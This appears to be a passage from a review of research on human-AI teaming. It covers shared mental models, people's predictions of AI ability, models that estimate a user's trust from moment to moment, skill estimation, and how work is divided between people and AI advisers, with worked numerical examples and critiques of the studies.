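Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, distinguish between what people believe, what a machine stores, and whether the actions of the two fit together. Giving an agent access to a team's documents changes only what the machine stores. If the team changes its mind but leaves the old plan in a shared folder, an agent that retrieves the plan may follow it. The paper cites a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which context files made agents more expensive to run and did not generally help them complete tasks. Lindley and colleagues drew their framework from two studies of teams and their experience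 of working with agents, and have not yet tested it.

Researchers can observe actions whatever the AI is made of, so the substitutes for a questionnaire mostly depend on what the AI does.

### Asking people to predict the AI

A direct test is to ask the person what the AI will do next, or whether its next answer will be right, and compare the prediction with the result. The total number of correct predictions can mislead, however. Suppose an AI fails in 10 cases out of 100. A user who always predicts success will be right 90 times without knowing when the AI fails. Another user foresees eight of the 10 failures but also raises 10 false alarms. This user is right only 88 times but is far better placed to catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers therefore need to report how many failures people foresaw and how many false alarms they raised, as well as the total.

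In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Their experiments showed that people's understanding of the AI, and the team's performance, depended on how simple the boundary was, how consistently the AI failed beyond it, and how many features the task had. It is easier to learn when an AI will fail if it fails on every photograph taken at night than if it fails on some of the night photographs taken in rain. So a slightly less accurate AI with more predictable errors could make a better partner. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of error.

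People can also judge an AI's work after seeing it. Walsh's 2023 Georgia Tech dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, describes an AI that placed an emergency resource on a city map and met all, most, few or none of a list of conditions. Participants rated how well it had done from 1 to 7. They were most accurate when it had met all or none, and they tended to sort its performance into a few categories instead of using the whole scale. Someone who sorts AI systems into "good" and "bad" may rely too much on the good ones and too little on the rest.

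### Stopping the task, and checking the log

In Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, a researcher pauses a simulation from time to time and asks the operator about the state of the simulated world. The researcher can ask the AI the same questions, or read the answers from its software, and compare its answers with the operator's. But the method measures what someone knows at that moment rather than their mental model. A pilot may give the wrong altitude because they were looking elsewhere, even if they understand the aircraft well.

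In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh built similar checks into a simulated Mars landing, with 90 participants in each of two phases. In most groups, the participant and the AI first separately judged whether conditions were safe, using the positions of satellites, the dust storms and the angle of entry. In all groups, they separately judged whether to go ahead with a proposed flight path. The participant saw the AI's view only after giving their own, and then made the final decision. People who had first seen the information about conditions made better judgements and were better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

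The two checks measure slightly different things. The AI's judgement of the conditions was always correct because the researchers had fixed it in advance, so a participant who agreed with it was also right. In the second phase, the AI was right about the flight path only 60% of the time, so a participant who always matched it would have been wrong 40% of the time.

Researchers can also compare what people expect with what happened. If a person says beforehand that the robot will leave the glass to them, but the log shows it reached for the glass in eight of 10 rounds, their model of the robot is wrong on that point. Lindley and colleagues describe work by Seo and colleagues (2021) in which, in simulated healthcare scenarios, software inferred from team members' actions that they had different models. The software needed a specification of the task and of how each member tends to act, which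 would be hard to provide outside a simulation.

### Recovering what people think an AI can do

When a person predicts that an AI will do badly on a test, they may think that the AI is weak or that the test is hard. Item response theory, which educational testers use to score exams, separates the two. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability *a* and difficulty *d*:

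P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% when it is one unit lower. Nobody observes *a* or *d* directly, so software estimates them from many results. A student who does well on every test gets a high ability, and a test on which everyone does badly gets a high difficulty.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, applied the same calculation to people's beliefs about an AI. They replaced the AI's actual scores with the scores people expected, which gave the AI's perceived ability and each test's perceived difficulty. If someone expects an AI to answer nine of 12 questions correctly and it answers six, the expected score corresponds to an *a* − *d* of about 1.1, and the actual score to 0. We can't tell from one test whether the person overrates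 the AI or underrates the questions' difficulty, but a series of tests makes it possible to separate the two.

In the experiment, 203 people in the United States answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the real scores. Kelly and colleagues matched the accuracy of the AI and human partners on each topic. For example, the strong human partners got 75% of the art questions right and the strong AI got 77%. Any large difference in how participants judged the two therefore came from the participants' beliefs rather than the partners' results.

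Without feedback, people expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and a human partner by 0.8. Feedback changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, people still rated a strong AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally strong person.

People noticed that an AI was better at some topics than others. A model with a separate perceived ability for each topic predicted their later estimates slightly better than a model with one overall ability. It typically assigned a probability of about 18% to the estimate a person actually made, compared with 16% for the simpler model and 8% for guessing at random among the 13 possible scores.

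However, people expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together more than they expected a person's to. In the groups with a weak AI, people lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round of feedback, including maths and video games, where they had already underrated it. A user who sees an AI with uneven skills fail at one job may therefore stop giving it jobs that it does well.

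Kelly and colleagues also tested whether people base their estimates of a partner's ability on their view of their own. For estimates of a human partner, the best-fitting model started from the person's view of their own ability and adjusted it up or down. For estimates of an AI, a model in which the estimates were independent of the person's view of themselves fitted slightly better. The AI result is fragile, because the margin was small and the other model fitted better among people who got no feedback.

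The study covers one kind of task, and its AI partners were language models from 2022 or earlier that got between 29% and 90% of the questions right, depending on the topic. People's expectations of AI have probably changed since then, and a software update can suddenly make an individual user's expectations out of date. The method also assumes that perceived ability varies smoothly, which may not hold, since Walsh found that people sort an AI's performance into a few categories. If a user thinks only in terms of "good at this" and "bad at this", a precise number for perceived ability may reflect the method's assumption more than the user's view.

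### Do better-matched models improve human-AI teams?

The 2022 review found no study that had both measured a shared mental model between people and an AI and linked it quantitatively to better performance. Hanna and Richards reported positive correlations in 2018, but they asked people to rate how well they and a virtual partner understood each other. Gervits and colleagues tested only models shared between robots.

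In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022) compared human-AI teams with all-human teams in a simulation of emergency services. The similarity of members' mental models was inconsistent in the human-AI teams, and people trusted their AI teammates less. Stating goals explicitly especially helped these teams. In their review *AI-teaming*, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues conclude that human-AI teams often underperform because of poor team cognition and mutual understanding. This is plausible, but testing whether poor understanding is the cause requires an experiment that changes what members understand and measures whether performance changes.

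Walsh ran such an experiment with 117 people. Over 12 tasks, each participant placed a resource on a grid of 100 coloured squares to earn as many points as possible, while an AI suggested a block of nine squares. Walsh gave some participants false information about the scoring and used a quiz to check that they had absorbed their instructions. Purple squares lost 25 points, but some participants believed that they earned 50. Red squares were valuable but out of bounds, and one version of the AI did not take this into account. The combinations made five groups:

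| What the participant believed | AI allows for the red squares | AI ignores the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Right about purple squares and about the AI | tested | not tested |
| Wrong about purple squares, but aware that the AI values them differently and can err | tested | tested |
| Wrong about purple squares, and told that the AI has the same information and is always accurate | tested | tested |

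Compared with fully informed participants, those wrong only about the purple squares scored about 13 points lower out of 100, and those also wrong about the AI scored about 22 points lower. Much of this gap has little to do with sharing a model, since anyone who thinks a square that loses points is valuable will score badly with any partner. Comparing the two misinformed groups is more informative. Participants who knew that the AI valued purple squares differently learned from their scores and largely caught up over the 12 tasks, while those who thought the AI was infallible improved much less.

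In the preliminary results of *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* (Walsh and Feigh, 2023), the AI's model of the person had a different effect. When the AI allowed for the squares that people couldn't use, scores rose by about five points, which could easily be chance. But people finished each task about eight seconds faster and made about five fewer clicks. Participants who understood the AI could make up for its inaccurate model of them by working harder. When only the AI had an accurate model of its partner, people put in less effort and scored worse than when both models were accurate.

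The "AI" in this experiment was a simple program that looked for the highest-scoring square, and the participants' beliefs came from written instructions. The results show that correct information about a partner can help, but not that people and a learning system would reach a similar understanding on their own, or that a higher similarity score would predict a better result.

*Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025) reports a later experiment from the same laboratory, in which 80 people supervised two AI agents after a storm. One agent placed food and the other placed a generator. Each agent also gave the supervisor a summary map of flooding and no-go areas. For half of the participants, the two maps conflicted. Half of each group received an explanation of how the agents processed information and where they went wrong.

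When the maps matched, the explanation made no difference to scores. When they conflicted, people who had not received it scored higher on average. They also took longer and checked more information, and Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflict made them vigilant. People with the explanation may have had an "illusion of understanding" at first.

The explanation saved time and effort and made people accept more of the agents' suggestions, but it did not improve how often they accepted correct suggestions and rejected wrong ones. If that rate stayed the same while acceptance rose, about half of the additional suggestions they accepted must have been wrong. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the explanation did not lead to over-reliance. When the maps conflicted, scores among people with the explanation rose by about one point per task, while the smaller rise among the others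 could have been chance. Twelve tasks are too few to show whether the people with the explanation would eventually have done better.

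## Estimating one person's trust from moment to moment

A questionnaire measures trust only when someone fills it in. Software that adapts to a person also needs estimates between questionnaires, after each thing the AI gets right or wrong. Researchers make these estimates with trust models, equations that predict a person's next trust rating from what has happened so far.

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* draws on earlier experiments for three regularities that a trust model should respect:

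- Trust depends on its previous value, so each event shifts it from where it was.
- Failures usually change trust more than successes do.
- Trust settles with experience, so a late failure matters less than an early one.

The third regularity rules out the most obvious model, which adds a fixed amount of trust for each success and subtracts a larger fixed amount for each failure. In that model, a failure after a thousand successes would lower trust as much as one in the first minute.

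### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang keep two numbers for each person. The first, α, stands for good experience with the AI, and the second, β, for bad experience. Predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the good experience as a share of the total:

trust = α / (α + β)

Every success adds a weight w_s to α, and every failure adds a weight w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent the attitude the person brings to the task. In this model, people differ only in these starting values and weights.

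Suppose that a person has α = 100, β = 50, w_s = 20 and w_f = 50. Their trust is then:

- now: 100 / 150 = 0.67
- after a success: 120 / 170 = 0.71
- after a failure: 100 / 200 = 0.50

The failure lowers trust about four times as much as the success raises it. Both effects shrink as the tally grows. After 100 tasks, 90 of them successful, α is 1,900 and β is 550, so trust is 0.78. One more failure would lower it only to 0.76.

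If the AI succeeds with a constant probability *r*, the starting values matter less and less, and trust settles at a level that depends only on *r* and the two weights:

long-run trust = *r* × w_s / (*r* × w_s + (1 − *r*) × w_f)

With 90% reliability, this is 18 / (18 + 5), or about 0.78. This person's trust ends below the AI's true reliability of 0.9, however long they work together. It would end at 0.9 only if the two weights were equal. But a trust rating of 0.78 doesn't necessarily mean the person expects the AI to succeed 78% of the time. They may still follow its advice whenever they should, so a designer would have to check how they rely on it before concluding that they trust it too little.

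A larger weight for failures doesn't always make failures more influential. Suppose someone with the same weights starts with α = 20 and β = 130, so their trust is 0.13. A success raises it to 0.24, and a failure lowers it to 0.10. The success has more effect because this person was expecting failure.

The model also predicts how scattered the person's ratings will be. It treats each rating as a draw from a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1. The curve's mean is α / (α + β), and the curve narrows as α and β grow. For example, α = 2 and β = 1 give the same mean as α = 200 and β = 100, but a much wider curve. Because α and β can only increase, the model assumes that everyone's ratings become more consistent with experience.

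### Fitting the model to a new person

Nobody can observe a person's weights, so the software infers them from ratings. It first takes earlier users who rated their trust after every task and finds, for each one, the four numbers that make their ratings most probable. The range of values across these users becomes the prior, or starting assumption, for a new user.

The newcomer then rates their trust a few times, and the software chooses the four numbers that maximise:

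log P(the four numbers) + the sum of log P(each rating, given the four numbers)

The first term favours values that were common among earlier users, and the second favours values that fit this person. The first term matters a lot when there are few ratings, and the second gains influence with each new rating. Between ratings, the software updates its prediction using only counts of the AI's successes and failures.

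Guo and Yang tested this on data from an earlier experiment, in which 39 people each completed 100 trials of a surveillance task with simulated drones. The drones detected threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability, and people rated their trust after every trial. The researchers treated each participant in turn as the newcomer and used data from the other 38 to set the prior. The model received the newcomer's first 10 ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the rest.

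Its root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.072, or about seven points on a 100-point scale. Lee and Moray's 1992 model, which predicts trust from its previous value and from recent performance, had an error of 0.101 on the same data.

The error depended on how many ratings the newcomer gave and when:

| Ratings at the start | Later ratings | Total before the last trial | Error |
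|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | every 2 trials | 54 | 0.059 |
| 10 | every 5 trials | 27 | 0.064 |
| 10 | every 10 trials | 18 | 0.072 |
| 10 | every 25 trials | 13 | 0.085 |
| 5 | every 10 trials | 14 | 0.076 |
| 20 | every 10 trials | 27 | 0.071 |
| 40 | every 10 trials | 45 | 0.068 |

Spreading the ratings out seems to work better than collecting most of them at the start. With 10 ratings at the start and 17 spread over the rest of the session, the error was 0.064, slightly lower than with 45 ratings collected mostly at the start. But these differences are small compared with those between participants.

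It is less clear how much the equations themselves contributed. Most people's trust barely changed late in the session, so a rule that repeated each person's last rating might also have done well, but Guo and Yang didn't include one in their comparison.

The paper acknowledges that the model assumes the AI's ability never changes. Suppose the AI in the earlier example gets worse after 100 tasks and fails five of the next ten. The model lowers its trust estimate only from 0.78 to 0.71, because it still gives the old successes full weight. A person who noticed the change might lose trust much faster. The model also needs an immediate record of whether the AI succeeded, and it has no category for partial success.

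### The people the model fits badly

Guo and Yang used this model to identify the three types of person described earlier. They grouped participants by the size of the model's error for each person and by the average logarithm of each person's ratings, which picks out people whose trust stays near zero. The oscillators were the people for whom the model's error was large.

So calling someone an oscillator partly means that this model can't predict their trust. Their trust may still follow a pattern. For example, it might depend on how well their own part of the job is going, which the model ignores.

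Chung and Yang report the average values that the model fitted to each type in their own experiment:

| | Starting α | Starting β | w_s | w_f | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 231.9 | 128.4 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.057 |
| Disbelievers | 71.8 | 335.2 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.064 |
| Oscillators | 3.8 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.243 |

On average, the Bayesian decision makers gave failures slightly less weight than successes. This is consistent with the second regularity. A person with these average values would start with trust of 0.64, and a failure would lower it about one and a half times as much as a success would raise it, because failure is less expected. Some of the extra influence of failures may therefore come from high expectations rather than special sensitivity to bad news.

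The disbelievers gave failures about 15 times as much weight as successes. With their average values and a detector that is right 66% of the time, trust would settle at about 0.11, so more experience with the same detector would hardly raise it. For the oscillators, the fitted values produce a nearly flat line in the middle of the scale, with a wide band of uncertainty.

Bhat and colleagues applied the model to a different task. Their 45 participants searched 100 houses in a simulated town while a drone recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Using the robot took about 10 seconds, and meeting a threat without it reduced the soldier's health. A recommendation counted as a success if following it earned more than doing the opposite. The model's error was 0.127, higher than in Guo and Yang's test, even though it received the first 20 ratings and every fifth one after that. The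 error may have been higher because participants disagreed with the researchers about how much time a soldier's health was worth, and therefore about which recommendations were good.

Both studies looked for personal traits that go with each type. In both, disbelievers had lower expectations of automation before they started, and oscillators were more extroverted than disbelievers. The other results were less consistent. Bhat and colleagues found a difference in agreeableness, but Chung and Yang did not. Chung and Yang did find one in neuroticism. They found differences in seven of the 28 traits they compared, but one or two would be expected by chance, and with only 14 oscillators it is hard to tell which are real.

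Chung and Yang suggest using their decision tree to screen for unusual users, because it identified 88% of the disbelievers and all of the oscillators. These figures may overstate how well the tree works on new people, because they seem to include participants whose data were used to build it. Chung and Yang set aside a fifth of the participants, or 26 people, to test the tree, but no whole number of correct answers out of 26 gives the reported accuracy of 70.0%. Getting 91 out of 130 does, and 88% is exactly 22 of the 25 disbelievers. If the figures do cover all 130 participants, the tree mislabelled 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers.

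### Learning from what the person does

The Beta model ignores the person's behaviour, so its estimate of a supervisor's trust stays the same even if they grab the controls. Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), introduced in 2015, treats such interventions as evidence of the person's trust. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, tested it on data from 21 people who supervised a robot as it steered along terrain boundaries. They could take over the steering at any time.

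OPTIMo divides a session into short windows and updates its estimate in two steps. It first predicts the new level of trust from the robot's performance, which runs from 0 (failing) to 1 (working well):

expected trust = previous trust + *a* + *b* × (current performance) + *c* × (change in performance)

For one participant, with three-second windows, *a* was −0.0089, *b* was 0.0153 and *c* was 0.0029. Trust rose by 0.0064 in each window when the robot kept working well. It fell by 0.0118 in the window when the robot first failed, and by 0.0089 in each further window until the robot recovered. By this rule, undoing six seconds of failure would take about nine seconds of good performance.

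OPTIMo then checks the prediction against what the person did. The probability of an intervention depends on the person's trust, how their trust has just changed, and whether they had another reason to take over, such as sending the robot to a different boundary. For the same participant, the model gives a 99.6% chance of intervening when trust is steady at 0.8, but about 9% when it is steady at 0.85. If this person leaves the robot alone, trust of 0.8 or below becomes very unlikely. OPTIMo applies Bayes' rule as in the earlier example with high and low trust, but with 300 possible levels instead of two.

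Such a sharp threshold looks suspicious, because OPTIMo fits ten parameters to each person from only five sessions of their data. But it usefully allows for other reasons to intervene, so it doesn't treat every takeover as a sign of distrust. It covers only reasons that the designer has thought of and the software can detect, so it wouldn't account for someone taking over because they were bored.

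Xu found that how often people intervened during a session was strongly related to the trust they reported afterwards, while the robot's own count of its failures was only weakly related. But intervention frequency didn't capture every change in trust. When participants repeated a scenario, their trust ratings changed even though they intervened about as often as they had the first time.

Xu fitted OPTIMo to each person's first five sessions and tested it on the next five. The error was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with whole-session windows. These errors aren't directly comparable with the Beta model's 0.072 because the tasks and ratings were different. Guo and Yang ran OPTIMo on their own data and got an error of 0.139, but they left out the interventions, which are its main advantage. They also point out that OPTIMo's rule is linear, as is the trust model inside Chen and colleagues'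 planner. In OPTIMo, a failure lowers trust by the same amount in the last session as in the first, which contradicts the third regularity.

Xu also compared personal and general versions of the Lee and Moray model. When the model was fitted separately to each participant, its error was 0.27. A single version fitted to everybody, using the same kinds of information, had an error of 0.14, which was lower even than that of OPTIMo with three-second windows. Each person had supplied only five trust ratings for training. With so little data, a model of people in general may predict an individual better than a model built from that individual alone. Guo and Yang's prior is a reasonable compromise, because it starts from people in general and moves towards the individual as ratings come in.

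### When trust spreads between teammates

A person's trust in an AI can also change because of what a colleague says about it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, a model of how trust spreads in teams, added this second-hand experience to the Beta model. When a colleague reports more trust in a drone than the listener has, the listener's α goes up:

increase in α = weight × (trust in the colleague) × (colleague's trust in the drone − own trust in the drone)

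When the colleague reports less trust, β goes up in the same way.

Suppose the listener's α and β are both 50, so their trust in the drone is 0.5. The colleague reports 0.8, the listener's trust in the colleague is 0.9, and the weight is 20. Then α rises by 20 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 5.4, and trust in the drone rises to 0.53. If the listener's trust in the colleague were only 0.3, trust in the drone would rise to 0.51. Seeing the drone succeed in person, with the same weight of 20, would raise it to 0.58.

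In the experiment, 15 pairs of people looked for threats in images over 15 sessions, with the help of two drones, one that was right 90% of the time and one that was right 60% of the time. In each session, each person worked with one drone, rated it and sent the rating to their partner. They then updated their rating of their partner's drone. The model's error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version that ignored second-hand experience had errors of 0.085 and 0.107.

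These figures describe how well the equations fit the ratings that the researchers used to set the parameters, so they don't show that TIP can predict new ratings. The full model also has six adjustable parameters for each person and drone, compared with four in the simpler version, which makes a closer fit easier. The experiment also encouraged people to follow their partners, because they rated the other drone just after seeing their partner's score and had little other information.

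Even so, people probably give some weight to their colleagues' opinions. Software that tracks only its own successes and failures will miss a loss of trust that began with a colleague's complaint. To use TIP, though, the software would need access to what colleagues tell each other about the AI, and the model assumes that they tell the truth.

### Estimating trust without asking

Someone using an AI at work may not want to rate their trust 18 times in an afternoon. Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether software could estimate a person's trust from the record of the interaction alone, without any ratings from that person. They trained and tuned their estimators on 45 people's sessions and tested them on another 30 people's sessions, each with 30 problems.

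| Estimator | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's accuracy over the last five problems | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| The AI's accuracy minus the person's own | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| A running average of the AI's right and wrong answers | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same average, weighted by the AI's stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
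| A regression model that predicts each change in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

F1 combines the share of real cases that an estimator finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a person's trust was low on 100 occasions, and an estimator raised 100 alarms and was right about 50, its F1 would be 0.5. None of the five scored higher. An AI that offered extra explanations whenever such an estimator signalled low trust would miss half of the occasions when trust was low, and half of its explanations would come when trust wasn't low.

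The Beta model's error of 0.072 is consistent with this, because the model used each person's own ratings. Those ratings show where a person's trust starts and how strongly it reacts to right and wrong answers. Without them, a running average gives the same estimate for two people who see the same series of right and wrong answers, even if one always rates their trust between 2 and 4 out of 10 and the other between 7 and 9. Guo and Yang's results support this explanation, since their model's error grew from 0.059 to 0.085 as ratings became less frequent.

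The five estimators were also quite simple. The running average has this form, where *r* is a number between 0 and 1:

new estimate = *r* × (1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) + (1 − *r*) × old estimate

It is consistent with only the first of the three regularities. It gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and the latest answer counts as much on the thirtieth problem as on the second. The first four estimators also ignore whether the person accepted the AI's advice, although Xu's results suggest that people's behaviour is better evidence of their trust than the robot's failures are. So the test is good evidence against these five estimators, but a better estimator might estimate trust more accurately from the same record. A more direct comparison would run the Beta model with no ratings from the new person, and give Srinivasan and Thomason's estimators a few ratings from each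 person.

*A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-based Recommendations* reports a better figure. Its regression model, which keeps a running total of a person's past experience, explained about 70% of the variation in trust, or a correlation of about 0.84 between predicted and reported trust. This figure alone doesn't show how well the model would work on new people. The paper suggests trying methods designed for sequential data.

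For now, the most dependable way to find out how much someone trusts an AI is to ask them occasionally. Srinivasan and Thomason found little sign that asking changes how people behave. Participants who rated their trust after each problem got 61.9% of their final answers right, compared with 60.2% for those who gave no ratings, and their over-reliance was 34.8%, compared with 37.2%. When the researchers tested an AI that adapts its explanations to the user's trust, they used the trust people reported rather than an estimate.

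### Reading trust from conversation

Conversation might offer a way around this problem. People often reveal what they think of an AI when they talk to it, and they may do so even before anyone knows whether its answer was right. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest training or prompting language models to estimate a user's trust from the conversation so far.

Some early evidence comes from a study described in Aptima's *Award recognizes students for outstanding human factors research*. Participants talked with a conversational agent after a series of events designed to produce different levels of trust. Machine-learning models then predicted their trust ratings from their words, the sound of their voices, or both. The best model used both and explained about two-thirds of the variation in trust. However, these conversations were about trust, and someone asking an AI to reformat a spreadsheet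 will probably reveal much less about how far they trust it.

Some cues may also mean the opposite of what a designer would expect. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 people played a resource allocation game with an AI and a human teammate who worked for the researchers and expressed high, neutral or low trust. The study tested whether this attitude spread to the participants and affected how closely their wording matched their teammates'. It links more mirroring with less trust, and interprets the mirroring as a response to uncertainty. Software that treated mirrored words as a sign of a good relationship would overestimate trust here.

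A language model can read a conversation without a list of cues chosen in advance. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), a pilot study of trust between people, gave one a series of five conversations between a professor and a student. After each, the researchers asked it about the two people's goals and how much trust existed between them, taking into account their willingness, competence and security. During their analysis, the researchers noticed that they hadn't made clear whose trust in whom the model should assess. A designer who asks a language model about "the level of trust" in a chat could run into the same problem, because the user may trust the AI but not the colleague whose report it is summarising.

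Researchers at Binghamton University, the University of Hawaii and Clemson University have built a tool that analyses how a chatbot gains or loses a user's trust during a conversation, according to Communications of the ACM's *AIs Capture Trust Cues*. They present it as an alternative to follow-up surveys, interviews and focus groups, but surveys are the obvious way to check whether it works. The test applied to Srinivasan and Thomason's estimators would require the tool to predict the trust ratings of people it had never encountered, including at moments when their trust was unusually high or low.

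## Estimating a person's skill and dividing the work

To decide which jobs to leave to a person, an AI needs an estimate of their skill, not only of how much they trust it. Ideally it has a separate estimate for each type of task, because a doctor who reads chest X-rays well may be worse at reading wrist X-rays. Skill is in one way easier to estimate than trust, because in many jobs the right answer eventually becomes known, and software can then count how often the person got it right.

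### Estimating skill from a record of answers

The simplest estimate is the person's success rate on each type of task. This rate is unreliable when there are only a few cases, so the software can start from how other people did, using the same kind of tally that Guo and Yang's model keeps for trust. Suppose earlier doctors read 70% of wrist X-rays correctly, and the designer gives that figure the weight of 10 cases, seven right and three wrong. A new doctor then reads two of the first four correctly:

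estimated success rate = (7 + 2) / (10 + 4) = 0.64

The doctor's own record so far is 50%, but four X-rays are too few to rely on alone. If the record is still 50% after 40 X-rays, the estimate falls to 27 / 50, or 0.54. The starting figure should count for more than 10 cases if nearly all doctors score close to 70%, and for less if their scores vary widely.

This calculation treats skill as fixed. Knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed in the 1990s for software that taught programming, allows for learning. It assumes that a person either has or hasn't learned a skill, and it needs four probabilities:

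- *L*, that the person has already learned the skill
- *s*, that someone who has learned it slips and answers wrongly
- *g*, that someone who hasn't learned it guesses right
- *t*, that someone who hasn't learned it does so during one attempt

After a right answer, the software first applies Bayes' rule and then adds the chance that the person learned something from the attempt:

P(learned, given a right answer) = *L*(1 − *s*) / (*L*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *L*)*g*)

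new *L* = P(learned) + (1 − P(learned)) × *t*

Suppose *L* is 0.4, *s* is 0.1, *g* is 0.2 and *t* is 0.1. A right answer raises the probability to 0.36 / 0.48, or 0.75, and the learning step raises it to 0.775. If the answer is wrong instead, the probability falls from 0.4 to about 0.08, and the learning step raises it to 0.17. The forecast for the next answer also has to allow for slips and guesses, so after a right answer, the chance of another is 0.775 × 0.9 + 0.225 × 0.2, or 0.74.

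The all-or-nothing assumption suits a small skill, such as a single rule of grammar, but it suits X-ray reading less well because doctors improve at that gradually. Item response theory puts ability on a continuous scale, but its simplest form treats ability as fixed.

### Deciding who takes which case

An AI can compare these estimates with an estimate of its own accuracy to divide the work. In learning to defer, an approach that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel set out in 2018, the AI keeps a case only if its expected error is lower than the person's. Suppose an AI shares X-rays with one of two doctors, Ana and Ben, and their error rates are:

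| | AI | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 10% | 6% | 15% |
| Wrist | 12% | 18% | 5% |
| Hip | 4% | 8% | 9% |

When Ana is on duty, the AI should pass her the chest X-rays and read the rest itself. With 100 X-rays of each type, the expected total is 6 + 12 + 4 = 22 errors. When Ben is on duty, the AI should pass him only the wrist X-rays, for an expected total of 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 errors. The AI working alone would make 26.

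An AI that used only the two doctors' average error rates, 10.5% on chests and 11.5% on wrists, would keep the chests and give the wrists to whichever doctor was on duty. That division is right for Ben, but with Ana it would produce 10 + 18 + 4, or 32 errors, which is more than the AI would make without a doctor.

The AI's expected error also varies within each type of case, so it might hand a blurred hip X-ray to one of the doctors even though it reads most hip X-rays better than either of them. If some mistakes do more harm than others, the AI should compare expected harm instead of error rates, and also account for the doctor's time. Designers can also train the AI and the deferral rule together, which lets the AI put more of its limited capacity into the cases that the person gets wrong.

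### Whether the person is able and willing

A person who could do a job well may still not do it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have studied this under the name artificial trust, which Azevedo-Sá and colleagues introduced in 2021 for an AI's estimate of how far it can count on a human. *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams* (Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues, 2024) reduces this estimate mainly to whether a teammate can do the task and whether they will.

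Estimates of skill and willingness are specific to a task and situation. If one person has a 90% chance of doing a job correctly but only a 50% chance of taking it on, the AI can expect success 45% of the time. With a colleague who has a 70% chance of doing it correctly and a 95% chance of taking it on, it can expect success 66.5% of the time. However, always giving jobs to willing people could overload them, and the most skilled person might have taken on the job if someone had asked.

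Willingness is hard to observe. In her dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) first tried to infer people's reliability from their ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities used in a standard model of trust between colleagues. Fifty-four people spent 10 minutes in a simulated supermarket, fetching products for two software agents. The software recorded their speed as a sign of ability, their favouring of one agent as a sign of benevolence, and their lying or giving up as signs of poor integrity. Participants also rated themselves on each quality.

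The self-ratings matched the corresponding records only weakly. The strongest correlation, about 0.3, was between how benevolent people said they were towards one agent and how much they favoured it. Hardly anyone lied or gave up. Of the 50 people who were asked about their goals, 39 said they tried to collect as many products as possible, 26 said they chose products that looked easy from the icon, and 25 said they chose nearby ones. Centeio Jorge concluded that people's choices depended more on the effort and reward of each task than on their attitude to the agents. That is plausible for a 10-minute game, but benevolence takes time to develop and may matter more between partners who have worked together for months.

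Her later experiment tested dividing work according to what people were willing to do. Seventy-two people each carried out two simulated rescue missions, with a different virtual robot each time. One robot proposed a plan based on which areas the person had said they were willing to enter, and the other always proposed the same equal split. To make people prefer to avoid water, the researchers slowed movement through it, added a beeping sound, and told participants that one of their goals was to spend little time there.

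People who could edit the plans made an average of 0.37 changes to the willingness-based plan and 1.20 to the fixed one. Among the 64 participants who were more willing to do some tasks than others, 56% said they would rather work with the willingness-based robot again, and 25% preferred the other. Trust did not differ significantly between the plans. Most participants ranked achieving all the goals and finishing quickly above their own willingness, and many explained that preferences should count for less when lives are at stake.

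This experiment shows that people like an AI to take their preferences into account, at least when doing so has no drawback. The robot asked people for their preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that an AI can infer them. The designers made the person and the robot equally good at every task, so the AI never had to choose between a willing teammate and a more capable one.

### Why a more accurate adviser may not help

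In learning to defer, the AI makes the final decision on the cases it keeps. In many jobs, though, a person decides every case and the AI only gives advice. Advice can improve a decision only when the person would otherwise have been wrong and is willing to follow it, so the most accurate AI may not be the most useful adviser.

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and can choose between two AI advisers:

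| | Person alone | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions where the person is sure | 57 right | 54 right | 36 right |
| 40 questions where the person is unsure | 20 right | 24 right | 34 right |
| Total | 77 right | 78 right | 70 right |

Adviser A is more accurate overall, but a person who takes advice only when unsure will get 81 right with A (57 + 24) and 91 right with B (57 + 34).

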